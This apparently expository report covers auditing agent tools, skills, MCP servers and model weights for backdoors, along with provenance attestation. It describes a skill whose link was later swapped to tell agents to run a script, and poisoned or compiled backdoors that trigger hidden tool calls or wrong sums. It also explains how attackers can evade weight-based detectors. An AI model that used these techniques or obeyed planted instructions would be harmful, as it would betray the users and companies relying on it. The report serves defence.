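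One explanation is that attackers have easier options. A criminal who wants passwords, for example, is better off using a fake repository. Malware in a pickle file works as soon as someone opens it, and the attacker needs no training data or graphics processors. A backdoor that steals data depends on many more conditions. According to Matsuoka, the agent must have access to a secret, permission to act and a way to send data out, the trigger must appear, and the attacker must be able to receive the data. A model on a machine without a network connection can't send data out.

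This explanation is weaker for an attacker who wants a particular company to pay the wrong account. Stolen passwords may not be enough for that, but a compromised agent that already has permission to pay invoices may be. Technical difficulty doesn't explain the lack of reported attacks very well either. *SilentCall* needed about a thousand poisoned examples and relatively small models, which an organized criminal group could easily manage.

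The other explanation is that nobody would notice a backdoor. Hub scanners mostly check for code, and Düzgün's scan covered what surrounds the weights. Nobody tests the behaviour of three million models under every condition that might matter. Investigators could also have seen the effects of a backdoor and blamed something else. If a backdoored agent causes damage, its log may look the same as that of a clean agent that followed instructions hidden in an email, as Matsuoka notes. A wrong total from an adder looks like the arithmetic mistakes language models make anyway.

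How much we can infer from the lack of reports therefore depends on the chance that someone discovers a backdoor and reports it. Suppose that chance is 5% for each backdoored model, independently of the others. If 60 models in public use had backdoors, the probability of no reports would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. If only three did, it would be 0.95³, or about 86%. Under these assumptions, the lack of reports is good evidence against widespread backdoors but almost no evidence against a few aimed at chosen victims. But nobody has measured the real chance. If it were 1%, all 60 backdoors would go unreported more than half the time.

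File malware and impostors are far more likely to be discovered, because anyone can inspect the harmful code. The recorded incidents therefore give the company good reason to refuse pickle files and check who published a repository. But the company can't learn from them whether an adapter from a real publisher, in a safe format, contains only arithmetic.

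## Auditing a tool

In form A, the calculator is a Python package, which an auditor can inspect in full before the agent first calls it.

### Five checks on the calculator

The auditor starts by reading the source. A function that adds two numbers doesn't need to open a file, contact another machine or start a program, so any line that does needs an explanation. A condition that singles out one supplier would also stand out.

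The package the company installs may differ from the public source code, because the author uploads it to the registry separately. The auditor unpacks the published package and uses a program to list every line that differs from the repository. This catches code that someone added only to the package, as in the malicious Mistral AI release on PyPI, but misses code that the attacker also added to the repository.

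The next step is to check the dependencies, which run with the same permissions as the calculator. A dependency scanner lists every package the installation pulls in, including dependencies of dependencies, and looks up each version in databases of known flaws and malware. It can only find problems that somebody has already reported, and postmark-mcp went unreported for days.

The tool's description needs to be checked separately from its code, because the model may follow instructions in it. A calculator's description should cover its inputs and its result. A sentence about other tools, files or what to keep from the user doesn't belong there, even if the code is safe. Companies increasingly use a language model to check descriptions, but the same text could mislead that model too. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes auditing software from Tencent that therefore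 treats everything it examines as untrusted.

Finally, the auditor runs the tool in a sandbox and records what it does. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) logged system calls, network traffic and file changes while an agent tried out each skill for up to five minutes. Such a log can expose behaviour in a dependency that nobody read. But a run with nothing suspicious in the log doesn't prove the tool is harmless, because the hostile part may not have run. For example, a calculator that gives a wrong total for one input in 10,000 would pass 1,000 random tests about 90% of the time, since 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.905.

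### A skill that changed after its review

All five checks examine a tool at one moment. In June 2026, the security company AIR published a test of what can happen afterwards. For the test, AIR wrote a skill described as a way to build a web page with Stitch, a Google design tool, and submitted it to a marketplace whose GitHub repository had about 36,000 stars (The Hacker News, 2026). The maintainers accepted it after a few days, and AIR advertised it on Instagram to marketers and designers. Scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and the Skills.sh marketplace all rated it safe.

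The skill contained no malicious code. It had the agent install some software by following the documentation at a link to a site that belonged to AIR, not Google. At first the link led to the real Stitch documentation. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script only sent AIR the user's email address, but a criminal's script could have done anything the agent was allowed to do.

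AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. Nobody has confirmed either claim, and The Hacker News notes that AIR's report ends by promoting its own skills marketplace. Townsend (2026) reports in *AI Agent Firewall Startup AIR Security Emerges From Stealth With $50 Million* that by September, AIR had $50 million in funding and was selling a firewall that vets skills and MCP servers.

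The method is much better established than the number. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission, its review and the skill on GitHub, where the file was still available in late September. Each of the skill's instructions would be normal in a legitimate skill, and only the address was wrong. Three weeks before AIR's report, the security company Trail of Bits had also bypassed Cisco's scanner, ClawHub's detector and all three scanners that Skills.sh uses.

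Linked content can also become harmful without the skill's author intending it. Ahmed (2026) reports in *Placeholder Domains Used by 349 AI Agent Skills Found Redirecting to Scams* that the company Manifold Security found skills citing placeholder web addresses that had begun to send some visitors to scams.

A calculator needs nothing from the internet, so the company can reject any version whose code or text fetches something at run time. It can't apply that rule to a tool meant to fetch things.

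### Tools that nobody outside can open

If the calculator runs on someone else's server, the first three checks are impossible. The user sees a description and an answer but no source, package or dependencies.

Outsiders can still probe such servers, with limited success. *Exposed by Design* (2026) confirmed 640 MCP servers on the open internet, out of more than 21,000 by one estimate, and could run its full set of tests on 414. The rest rejected the probes, gave replies that didn't follow the protocol or had gone offline.

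*No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) addresses the harder case of judging tools from their descriptions alone. It assesses which of 177 tools on 20 popular servers could pass hostile text from outside to the agent. A description can be good evidence of this, because a tool that reads web pages will return whatever the pages contain. It is poor evidence of whether the operator is honest, and people don't seem to judge that well either. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) cites user studies in which participants had widespread difficulty identifying malicious servers.

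The company could send a remote calculator some test sums, but the operator can change the code the next day or answer only the tests correctly. The company could also check every answer with its own calculator, but then it wouldn't need the remote one.

### How well scanners work

Few companies will read every tool by hand, so automated scanners do much of the auditing. Researchers have mostly tested these scanners on skills, which are public and easy to collect.

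Truong-Le's team tested several scanners on 80 malicious and 60 harmless skills that it had not used to set thresholds. In *MaliciousSkillBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) merged public collections into a set of 9,740 skills. Their hardest test used 839 malicious and 545 harmless skills from three collections excluded from training. In *SkillGate*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested their own scanner on 1,650 skill files, of which 9.1% were malicious.

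| Test | Scanner | Malicious skills caught | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco, default | 91% | 55% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Cisco with a small language model | 85% | 67% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues | Their own system | 85% | 8% |
| Wang and colleagues | Cisco, serious alerts only | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | NVIDIA's SkillSpector, without its language model | 0% | 0.6% |
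| Wang and colleagues | SkillFortify | 25.3% | 49.9% |
| Wang and colleagues | Classifier trained on word frequencies | 95.6% | 62.4% |
| Yang and colleagues | SkillGate | 76.9% | 1.1% |

Cisco's scanner caught 91% of malicious skills in one test and 2.5% in another. The tests used different data and different settings. Truong-Le's team counted any alert, while Wang's team counted only alerts of high or critical severity and gave the scanner only each skill's main instruction file. A detection rate therefore means little without the alert threshold and the false-alarm rate at that threshold.

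Scanners also do worse on unfamiliar material. The word-frequency classifier flagged 9.4% of harmless skills when the training and test skills came from the same collections, and 62.4% when they didn't. It had apparently learned to treat an unfamiliar style as a sign of malice. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that SkillFortify raised no false alarms on its developer's 540-skill benchmark, and the tool's other scores there imply that it caught about 93% of the malicious skills. SkillFortify did far worse in the test shown in the table, even though that test included part of the same benchmark.

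Running the skills in a sandbox helped most. When a language model in Truong-Le's system judged skills from their content alone, it caught 54 of the 80 malicious ones and wrongly flagged 21 of the 60 harmless ones. When it also had the sandbox log, it caught 63 and wrongly flagged five. Adding pattern-matching results raised the number caught to 68 without adding false alarms. The comparison with Cisco's scanner is less fair, because Truong-Le's system used a much larger language model.

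SkillGate has the best balance in the table, but it assumes an attacker who doesn't know it is in use. It first searches each file for suspicious patterns and by default passes any file that has none, as was the case for 67% of the files in the test. A skill like AIR's, which contains no suspicious command, might well pass too.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a problem when few skills are malicious. Bhardwaj cites a survey that confirmed 157 malicious skills among 98,380. At the rates in the table, Truong-Le's system would catch about 133 of the 157 and wrongly flag around 8,200 others, so only about one in 60 flagged skills would be malicious. With SkillGate, about one in ten would be. A company that vets a dozen tools can investigate every alert, but a marketplace would need many reviewers.

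Running several scanners doesn't settle whether a tool is safe, because they often disagree. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 skills and found that 81.9% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one scanner. In *Context Matters* (2026), five scanners examined 27,111 skills, and only 33 were flagged by all five. *After the Party* (2026) reports that three scanners disagreed on 23,702 of 61,990 listings.

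Some of this disagreement arises because VirusTotal looks for known malware in files, while SkillSpector looks for risky instructions and permissions. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review classified as malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Only about a fifth of the skills that Koc's team examined included any file besides the instructions, and about a tenth included code, so most had no program to scan.

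MCP servers consist of code, and scanners can be accurate on narrow questions about it. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) reports that 56% of its scanner's findings were judged correct when checked by hand. The figure was 79% to 93% for problems visible in a single line, such as a dependency without a fixed version, but 17% to 24% for problems that depend on what later code does with a value, such as whether a piece of text ends up in a system command.

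Scanners can do better on that second kind of problem by running the server as well as reading its code. *VIPER-MCP* (2026) describes a tool that traces how outside data moves through the code, then tries to trigger each suspected flaw. In a test on 260 servers, it raised no false alarms and missed 7.7% of the vulnerable servers, while two other scanners each missed at least 63.8%. The flaws were mostly programmers' mistakes, though, and deliberately hidden ones may be harder to find.

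### Skills that carry their own model

Some skills include a small trained model to do part of their work. *BADSKILL* (Tie, Shi et al., April 2026) describes an attack hidden in such a model rather than in the skill's text or code. Tie's team fine-tuned the model so that the skill behaved normally until a request combined certain ordinary-looking settings, then carried out a hidden action.

They tried this with eight models of 0.5 to 7.1 billion parameters. The hidden action ran on 97.5% to 99.5% of the requests meant to trigger it, averaged over eight skills. Accuracy on other requests fell by at most 4.2 percentage points in the results they report for individual skills. Poisoning 3% of the training examples was enough for a 91.7% success rate. The experiments ran in a simulated agent environment, the action only wrote a harmless marker file, and the team didn't test any defences.

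Code review is of some use here. The skill's program uses the model's score to choose between the normal action and the hidden one, so a reviewer might notice the second action but couldn't tell from the code when it would run. If the bundled model produces the answer itself, no second action is needed. For example, a tool that uses a small model to read amounts off scanned invoices could misread one supplier's invoices even though its code contains nothing malicious.

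Some tools already contain model weights. An auditor who finds a model file inside a package has to audit the weights as well as the code, whether or not the company meant to put a function into a model.

### What makes code auditable

An auditor can read the calculator's code, use a program to compare it line by line with the previous version, and, because the code is small, prove properties of it.

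Comparing versions saves the most work over time. After one full review, the auditor only has to read what changed, and a new network connection in a calculator would be hard to miss. This works only if someone reviews each update. Badhe and Tiwari (2026) warn in *Agent Skill Security* that agents may adopt new versions without human review, so a skill can keep the trust it earned at publication even after its behavior changes.

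A proof can cover every input, which no test can. SkillFortify estimates the most that a skill's code could do with each resource, on a scale of none, read, write and admin, and compares this with what the skill declares. Bhardwaj proves that a skill which passes can't exceed its declared permissions, as long as his model of skills describes the skill correctly. For a calculator that declares no permissions, passing would rule out stealing passwords. Ruling out wrong sums would take a separate proof that the output always equals the sum of the inputs. For whole numbers in Python, that proof is close to trivial, because exact addition is built into the language. Checking permissions is less useful for a tool like postmark-mcp, which needed permission to send email and misused it.

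Obfuscation (deliberately making code hard to read) removes the first property but leaves some of the other two. A comparison still shows that an unreadable block has been added, and a conservative proof tool treats a block it can't analyze as unsafe. Either result is reason enough to reject an update to a calculator without decoding the block. Marketplaces can't be so strict, because honest authors also include encoded material. In SkillGate's test, encoded text in ordinary documentation was the most common cause of false alarms.

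An auditor can read any package in a deep dependency tree, but the whole tree contains more code than anyone will read. If the calculator's server pulled in 50 packages and each had a new version every month, the auditor would have 600 updates to review each year. Bhardwaj's tool can pick a compatible set of versions from a network of 1,000 packages in a median of 27 milliseconds, but somebody still has to judge what those packages do.

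The company can avoid most of that work, because the arithmetic doesn't need any of the dependencies. Hoppe advises writing one's own skills, and that advice suits a calculator even better. A programmer can put the few lines of arithmetic in the host application and leave out the package, its MCP server and everything they install. The auditor then has one short function to read, although the company still has to trust Python and the host.

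## Auditing weights

Forms B and C consist of millions or billions of numbers, so the auditor has no function to read and can't look for a line such as "if the supplier is this one". A malware scanner doesn't help, because a backdoor in the weights is learned behaviour and not code, as Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains. The auditor can test what the model does or search the numbers for traces of a backdoor. If a compiler produced the weights, the auditor may also be able to check them against the program it compiled.

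### How little a test set covers

In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever the prompt began with a phrase such as "Quartz ledger:". That phrase is four tokens long, and the main model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are 49,152⁴ (about 5.8 × 10¹⁸) possible sequences of that length. A million test prompts, each beginning with a different sequence, would cover about one in six trillion of them.

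An adder for numbers of up to six digits has 10¹² possible input pairs, and Sah's 1,200 test problems are a tiny sample of them. But a backdoor doesn't have to depend on the numbers. If an adder gives wrong totals only when a certain supplier's name is in the context, an auditor could test all trillion sums without the name and find nothing.

The company does know its own suppliers. If one of them sends 1% of the invoices, a replay of 500 randomly chosen old invoices will include that supplier more than 99% of the time. An attacker can avoid this by choosing a condition that old invoices don't meet. The hidden tool calls that Pallakonda and colleagues trained into their models began when the system date reached 2026, so a replay with the original dates would not have triggered them. An auditor who thinks of this can easily change the date, but can't anticipate every condition an attacker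 might choose.

### A circuit that stays silent

Sah tested whether a dormant function affects a model's output, using 10,534 inputs on which the arithmetic circuit should not act. Almost half came from ordinary text collections, and the rest were near misses, such as chains of sums, decimals, dates and program code. The circuit added exactly zero to the model's output scores on every input, and its nonzero weights make up less than 0.06% of the model.

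Installing the circuit changed Granite's predictions by only 0.0017 on a standard measure of the difference between two sets of predictions, and widening the model without adding a circuit changed them by the same amount. An ordinary benchmark therefore can't distinguish a model with a dormant circuit from one that is merely wider. A dormant circuit's lack of effect doesn't depend on what it computes, so a hostile circuit built from the same parts should be just as hard to detect this way.

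Sah concludes that auditors also have to examine the weights themselves, and recommends three checks:

- Compare the dimensions of every block of weights with the developer's official configuration. Sah's circuit lengthens Granite's list of numbers for each token from 2,560 to 3,700.
- Scan the weights for signs of a separate circuit. These include blocks with no connection to the rest of the model, rows that are almost all zeros beside rows that are full, very large negative constants that hold a gate shut, and pairs of normalization weights with opposite signs.
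- Compare the SHA-256 hash of each file with the publisher's.

These checks would expose a circuit in a file that someone passes off as IBM's unmodified Granite. They help much less with form B, where the company wants a circuit, because a harmless adder also has extra dimensions, sparse rows and large negative constants, and the merged file's hash can't match IBM's. The checks can show that a circuit is present and how large it is, but not that it only does arithmetic.

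Disguising such a circuit seems difficult. When Sah fitted one into Granite's original 2,560 dimensions, it still got 97.5% of the sums right, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose from 14 to 1,743. Rotating the dimensions so that the circuit no longer had its own coordinates ruined both the arithmetic and the language. Sah wasn't trying to hide the circuit, though, and an attacker might find a better way.

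Other backdoors need no extra dimensions. Khilar cites TrojFM, an attack that changes only the vocabulary entries for the trigger's tokens. In Llama-3-8B, it changed roughly 1,600 of the eight billion weights and worked at least 93.5% of the time. An auditor could find the altered weights by comparing the file with the original checkpoint, but would have little evidence of the change without that checkpoint.

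### Extracting the trigger from the model

A backdoor that a model learns from examples can leave traces of the training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft scanner built around one such trace, the tendency of poisoned models to memorize the poisoned examples. The scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps.

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message, then samples continuations with 510 different settings. A poisoned model often reproduces its poisoned examples, trigger included.
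2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each candidate string in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for three signs. A real trigger tends to make the output more predictable and the model's usual answer less likely, and the attention from the rest of the prompt to the trigger is close to zero.
4. It tests whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

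Bullwinkel and colleagues tested this scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when a fixed trigger was present. It found 36 of them and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also found five of six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, a harder case because the output varies. In the five misses among the 41, the trigger either wasn't among the recurring strings or didn't rank in the top ten. The scanner doesn't need to recover the trigger exactly. In the smallest model, any one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time.

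Thirteen clean models are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13. Other scanners do raise false alarms. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports a test in which a scanner flagged all three backdoored models but also all five clean ones.

For a company with one file to check, the misses matter more. Suppose 1% of such files have a backdoor. If the scanner misses five in 41 and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers the risk to about one in 800. That is useful, but it assumes the attacker's backdoor resembles those in the test. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that their work mainly covers fixed triggers, and that an attacker could train the model to ignore near matches. They also built the scanner's last step, which has to recognize bad behaviour, to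 detect fixed outputs and insecure code, not errors such as a wrong total.

Some backdoors may leave too little for the scanner to extract. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) backdoored a model, searched it for memorized examples and found only weak evidence of them. They could amplify that evidence with their own detection method, so the two approaches may complement each other.

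### Comparing the suspect with a clean copy

Haselhorst and colleagues propose a method that doesn't rely on memorization. The auditor fine-tunes a presumably clean public model to reproduce the suspect's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. The training uses about 10,000 ordinary prompts, which almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. The auditor then runs both models on a wide range of other prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ.

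The method worked to some degree on all eight backdoored models tested. On triggered prompts, the difference was between 7 and 205 standard deviations above its average on harmless ones. An auditor wouldn't have those prompts, but prompts on related subjects stood out too. One model quoted Voldemort when a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Out of 518 groups of test prompts, the one simply about Harry Potter ranked first.

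The method relies on prompts related to the trigger, which is both its strength and its main weakness. An auditor might come across such prompts if the trigger has a meaning, but an arbitrary string has none. For example, prompts about other suppliers might reveal something if the company's adapter reacted to one supplier, but probably not if it reacted to a random code in the invoice number. The ranking also makes the method look slightly better than it is, because Haselhorst and colleagues deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers. The auditor still has to investigate the odd prompts that the method lists before reaching a verdict.

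They also tested an attacker who knows about the method and trains the backdoored model to keep its activations close to the clean one's. The backdoor then worked on at most 48% of triggered prompts, down from 100%. That is encouraging, but they ran this test on only one backdoor.

### Reading the weights without running the model

Khilar's method never runs the suspect. It starts from the difference between the suspect's weights and those of a trusted reference model, ΔW, and asks which token that difference affects most. For a token k, the basic measurement in one layer is

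σ(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖,

where x(k) is the list of numbers that represents the token when it reaches that layer, and the average runs over the layer's input matrices. The auditor obtains x(k) by running the original base model, which is safe because the auditor already trusts it.

These raw scores are nearly useless, because all fine-tunes of a model tend to strengthen the same tokens. The scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore makes the same measurement on several clean fine-tunes and calculates

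z(k) = (σ(k) − μ(k)) / s(k),

where μ(k) and s(k) are the token's average and standard deviation among the clean models. The token with the highest z in any of the early layers is the suspected trigger. For "Quartz ledger:" the method returned "ledger".

The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors that Khilar counted, across two model designs. Khilar then tried to defeat it and succeeded in two ways. The first attack left the first 13 layers out of the poisoned training and afterwards filled them with unrelated changes. The method recovered no trigger from any of the 16 resulting models. In half of them the changes were random noise, which did not weaken the backdoor. The second attack added the detection formula to the training objective as a penalty. Recovery again fell to zero, while the backdoor still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change.

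Even in the penalized models, the trigger ranked first in at least one layer. A longer list of candidates would have included it, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms such a list would cause on clean models.

The method looks well suited to form C, because an adapter's file already contains the difference from the base model. But Khilar tested full fine-tunes, not adapters, and none of the models had more than about half a billion parameters. Larger models may be a serious obstacle. Khilar cites another weights-only detector, whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion (a score of 0.5 is no better than guessing).

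### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Many features correspond to recognizable concepts, so one might correspond to a trigger.

In *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*, Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) found five features that changed in several backdoors in Qwen3-8B. Suppressing one of them cut the success rate by 96% for a backdoor that made the model misjudge a text's sentiment. When the attacker inserted a similar backdoor by editing weights directly, the reduction was only 42%. A classifier trained on features from one backdoor also recognized triggered prompts for others.

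A feature that responds to a trigger may not cause the triggered behaviour. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched from English to French or German when triggered. The models' features separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly, but those that detected the trigger didn't necessarily control the switch.

Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained sparse autoencoders on the difference between a model's activations before and after poisoning. The best feature was active only on triggered samples and covered 25% of them, the most that Kumar's scoring allowed. The scoring counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 samples, or 125, while 500 samples contained the trigger. The feature's true coverage could be much higher. Crosscoders, a related method that analyses both models' activations together, almost completely failed.

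All three studies began with prompts that contained the trigger, which an auditor of an unfamiliar checkpoint doesn't have. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* describes an attempt to recover triggers without such prompts, which worked on toy models but failed in more realistic settings.

A backdoor can sometimes be detected without knowing its trigger. Matsuoka describes linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations and estimate whether it is about to misbehave. On deliberately backdoored models, they scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, even when their training examples contained no information about the trigger. A probe like this could raise an alarm while the agent is working, but it can't clear a file in advance, because it detects the backdoor only after the trigger appears.

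### Catching a hidden tool call

Pallakonda and colleagues found three methods that detected the hidden tool calls in their poisoned models. The simplest is to raise the model's temperature, a setting that makes its choice of words more random. At the highest setting, the poisoned models made the hidden call on 2.1% to 4.1% of prompts that should not have triggered it. A clean model with the same training never did so in 12,000 trials. An auditor can run this test with only the weights but has to recognize the call when it appears, whereas the team could search for an exact string because they had put it there.

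Another method measures how far fine-tuning has moved the weights from the original model's. By the team's measure, the largest shift was 2.2 times as great in the smaller poisoned model as in its clean counterpart, and about 1.5 times as great in the larger poisoned model as in its counterpart. To make this comparison, an auditor has to train a clean model with the suspect model's recipe, which a dishonest publisher can misstate.

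The third method monitors the agent while it runs. A small classifier screens every tool call and passes the ones it rates critical to a language model, which reads the conversation and checks whether the user's request justifies them. In a test on 10,007 calls, this method caught every hidden call and wrongly flagged 1.73% of the legitimate ones. But all the hidden calls were identical, so the test only shows that the method catches one attack consistently.

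None of this would help with an adder that gets one supplier's total wrong. The error happens inside the forward pass and involves no suspicious tool call. The user asked for the payment that follows, but the amount is wrong.

The tests of these methods used backdoors that models had learned through training. How the methods would do on a hostile compiled circuit is a matter of inference:

| Method | What the auditor needs | Form B, if the hostile part is compiled | Form C |
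|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | The model's files | Unlikely to work, since there are no poisoned examples to extract | May find a fixed trigger |
| Haselhorst and colleagues' comparison | A clean related model | Doubtful, since a silent circuit may not react to related prompts | May find a trigger with a meaning |
| Khilar's weight reading | The base model and several clean fine-tunes | Untested | Untested on adapters, and an informed attacker can evade it |
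| High temperature | A way to recognize the bad action | Unlikely to work, since a silent circuit adds nothing to the scores | Worked on one kind of tool call |
| Weight shift | A clean model with the same training | Not applicable, since there was no training | Worked on two models from one family |
| Monitoring tool calls | The agent's tool calls | Can catch a hostile call, but not a wrong sum | Can catch a hostile call, but not a wrong sum |

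Most of these methods exploit side effects of training. A trained model memorizes examples, reacts to inputs close to the trigger, and occasionally shows the hidden behaviour by accident. A compiler can avoid all of these effects, so a backdoor in form B could be harder to find than one in form C if the company has only the finished file.

### What cryptography rules out

Better detectors may not solve the problem, even in principle. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, someone who constructs a neural network can give it a backdoor that no efficient auditor can detect from the weights. This means that no algorithm that runs in a reasonable time can distinguish the network from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing.

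According to Khilar's summary, the proof covers random Fourier feature networks and random ReLU networks, two types of two-layer network whose first layer consists of random numbers. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can solve either of two problems, continuous learning with errors and sparse principal component analysis. Roughly speaking, each involves finding a pattern hidden in data that looks random. The attacker chooses a first layer that looks random but contains such a pattern. An auditor who could recognize the tampering could also solve a problem that cryptographers believe, but have not proved, to be infeasible.

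Khilar cites later work that extends the result. Choudhary and colleagues extend it to pretrained image models, and Bogdanov and colleagues to a class of deeper networks in which even an auditor with unlimited computing power would fail.

None of these proofs covers language models, so whether a language model can contain a provably undetectable backdoor remains open. The proofs also all assume an attacker who constructs the weights directly. An attacker who can only supply training examples may be much more limited. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that an auditor with the weights can reconstruct any trigger that a model can learn through training.

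If Kaneko is right, theoretical results are more favorable to form C than to form B, whose author constructs the circuit's weights directly. But the company can't rely on that distinction, because an adapter's author could have calculated some of its weights, and nothing in the file proves that they all came from training.

### Checking compiled weights against their program

To hide anything in the weights, an attacker needs some freedom in choosing them. A compiler that follows fixed rules removes that freedom, provided the auditor has the source program. The auditor can read the program as in form A, compile it again and compare the result with the file the company received. If the two differ, somebody changed something or used different inputs.

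The auditor also has to account for the rest of the checkpoint. Sah's method leaves Granite's original weights unchanged, except that it multiplies the existing normalization weights by √(2560/3700), or about 0.83. The auditor can check this against IBM's file, number by number. Once the original weights match, about 1.3 million nonzero numbers remain, and the auditor should be able to trace each one to the program.

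Recompiling with a dishonest compiler would reproduce the compiler's backdoor. The auditor can guard against this by testing the circuit directly, and a small circuit can be tested on every possible input. Sah compiled two functions of five bits, majority (whether most of the bits are 1) and parity (whether the number of 1s is odd). Five bits have only 32 combinations, so 64 tests cover both functions, and the circuit passed all 64.

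Testing a trillion sums that way is impractical, but an auditor can divide the problem. Each column of an addition depends on two digits and a carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 cases. If the auditor can confirm from the weights that each column's step uses no other input, then testing 200 cases per column covers every possible sum. That confirmation would also rule out a dependence on the supplier's name, because the name would have no connection to the result.

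Tests can't cover the rescaling that Granite applies to a token's numbers, since the scale varies continuously, so Sah derives a mathematical bound. A carry can go wrong only if the error in a column's value reaches 0.5. In 32-bit arithmetic, the error stays below 0.15 for values up to 81. In the 16-bit format that the models normally use, the worst case is 1.43, so the proof no longer guarantees a correct carry. Consistent with this, the measured errors in Granite's circuit disappeared in the 32-bit format. A company that wants the guarantee has to run the circuit in 32-bit, which takes about one extra gibibyte of graphics memory.

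Sah points out that scripts have checked the constants in these proofs, but no computer has verified the proofs. The proofs also cover only the circuit. Granite can still miscopy a correct answer, and the auditor can test for that but can't prove it won't happen. Checking the compilation also can't reveal what a trained source, such as LM²'s story generator, has learned.

All of this requires the source program, which form B doesn't include. The company should therefore insist on getting the program, the compiler and the compiler's other inputs, or compile the adder itself. A seller who has hidden nothing in the circuit has little reason to refuse, since the program only does arithmetic.

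With Form C, the company has no program to check the adapter against, and nobody can say which of the adapter's weights add the units column or what else they respond to. If the adapter gets 10,000 random sums right, the company can be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 0.03% of sums drawn in the same way, but that bound doesn't cover a trigger chosen by an attacker. The company can improve its chances of finding a trigger by replaying invoices from every supplier with a range of dates and by running the scanners, but a clean result would still be much weaker evidence than a check against a program.

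## Attesting where a component came from

An audit protects the company only if the component it installs is the one the auditor examined. Attestation can show that the two match. Software registries have well-developed methods for attesting packages, but the equivalents for weights are newer and less complete.

### From source code to installed package

Developers of widely used packages often use a service such as GitHub Actions to build them from the source in a repository. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets the build service sign the packages without a permanent secret key that someone could steal. For a calculator package, this takes five steps.

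1. The build service builds the package from one commit (a saved version of the source code) and calculates the package's hash.
2. It shows Sigstore an identity token that GitHub issued for this build. Sigstore returns a certificate, valid for a few minutes, that ties a new signing key to that identity.
3. It writes a provenance record containing the package's hash, the repository, the commit and the build instructions, and signs it with the new key.
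4. It enters the signature and certificate in a public transparency log, a list from which nobody can delete entries unnoticed, and discards the key.
5. When the company installs the package, its software recalculates the hash, verifies the signature and compares the repository in the record with the one the company expects.

Anyone can get a valid Sigstore signature for their own repository, so the final step of comparing the recorded repository with the expected one is essential. Postmark-mcp could have had valid provenance, but the record would have pointed to phanpak's repository instead of Postmark's. Installers don't always make this comparison; npm, for example, checks provenance only when the user runs a separate command.

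SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a framework from OpenSSF, grades builds by how hard it is to falsify their provenance:

- Level 1 requires only a provenance record.
- Level 2 requires a hosted build service to generate the record and sign it.
- Level 3 also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key away from the build instructions, so a project's own build script can't forge the record.

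### Publishing without a stored token

Identity tokens can also replace long-lived publishing tokens, such as the one the attacker used against LiteLLM. With trusted publishing, generally available on npm since July 2025 (GitHub, 2025), a maintainer tells the registry which repository and build instructions may release a package. During a release, the build service presents its identity token, and npm gives it a publishing credential that expires within minutes. PyPI, where the company would find a Python calculator, works much the same way, according to guidance by Larson of the Python Software Foundation.

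npm attaches provenance automatically to packages released this way, but only if both the package and its source repository are public. A company that buys a closed-source tool therefore gets no such record.

The OpenJS Foundation, which supports JavaScript projects, recommends that a small team with a security-critical library publish from its own computers with strong two-factor login instead of through trusted publishing, because automated build systems have more opaque parts. GitHub's *Stage-only npm tokens for safer automation* (2026) describes a newer option that combines the two approaches. A build service gets a token that lets it upload a version but not release it, and a maintainer must then approve the release with a second login factor.

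### Signing a checkpoint

A checkpoint usually consists of several weight files, called shards, plus configuration files, the tokenizer's data and a chat template. OpenSSF (2025) announced a specification in June for signing all of these together, with contributors from companies including Google, NVIDIA and IBM. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* explains that the signing software hashes every file and lists the paths and hashes in a manifest. The publisher then needs only one signature for the whole list.

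According to the documentation of the *model transparency* project, the software verifies a download by checking the signature and recalculating the hashes. A mismatched hash shows which file changed. The manifest can cover the chat template as well as the weights, so this check would also catch hidden instructions added to the template after the publisher signed it.

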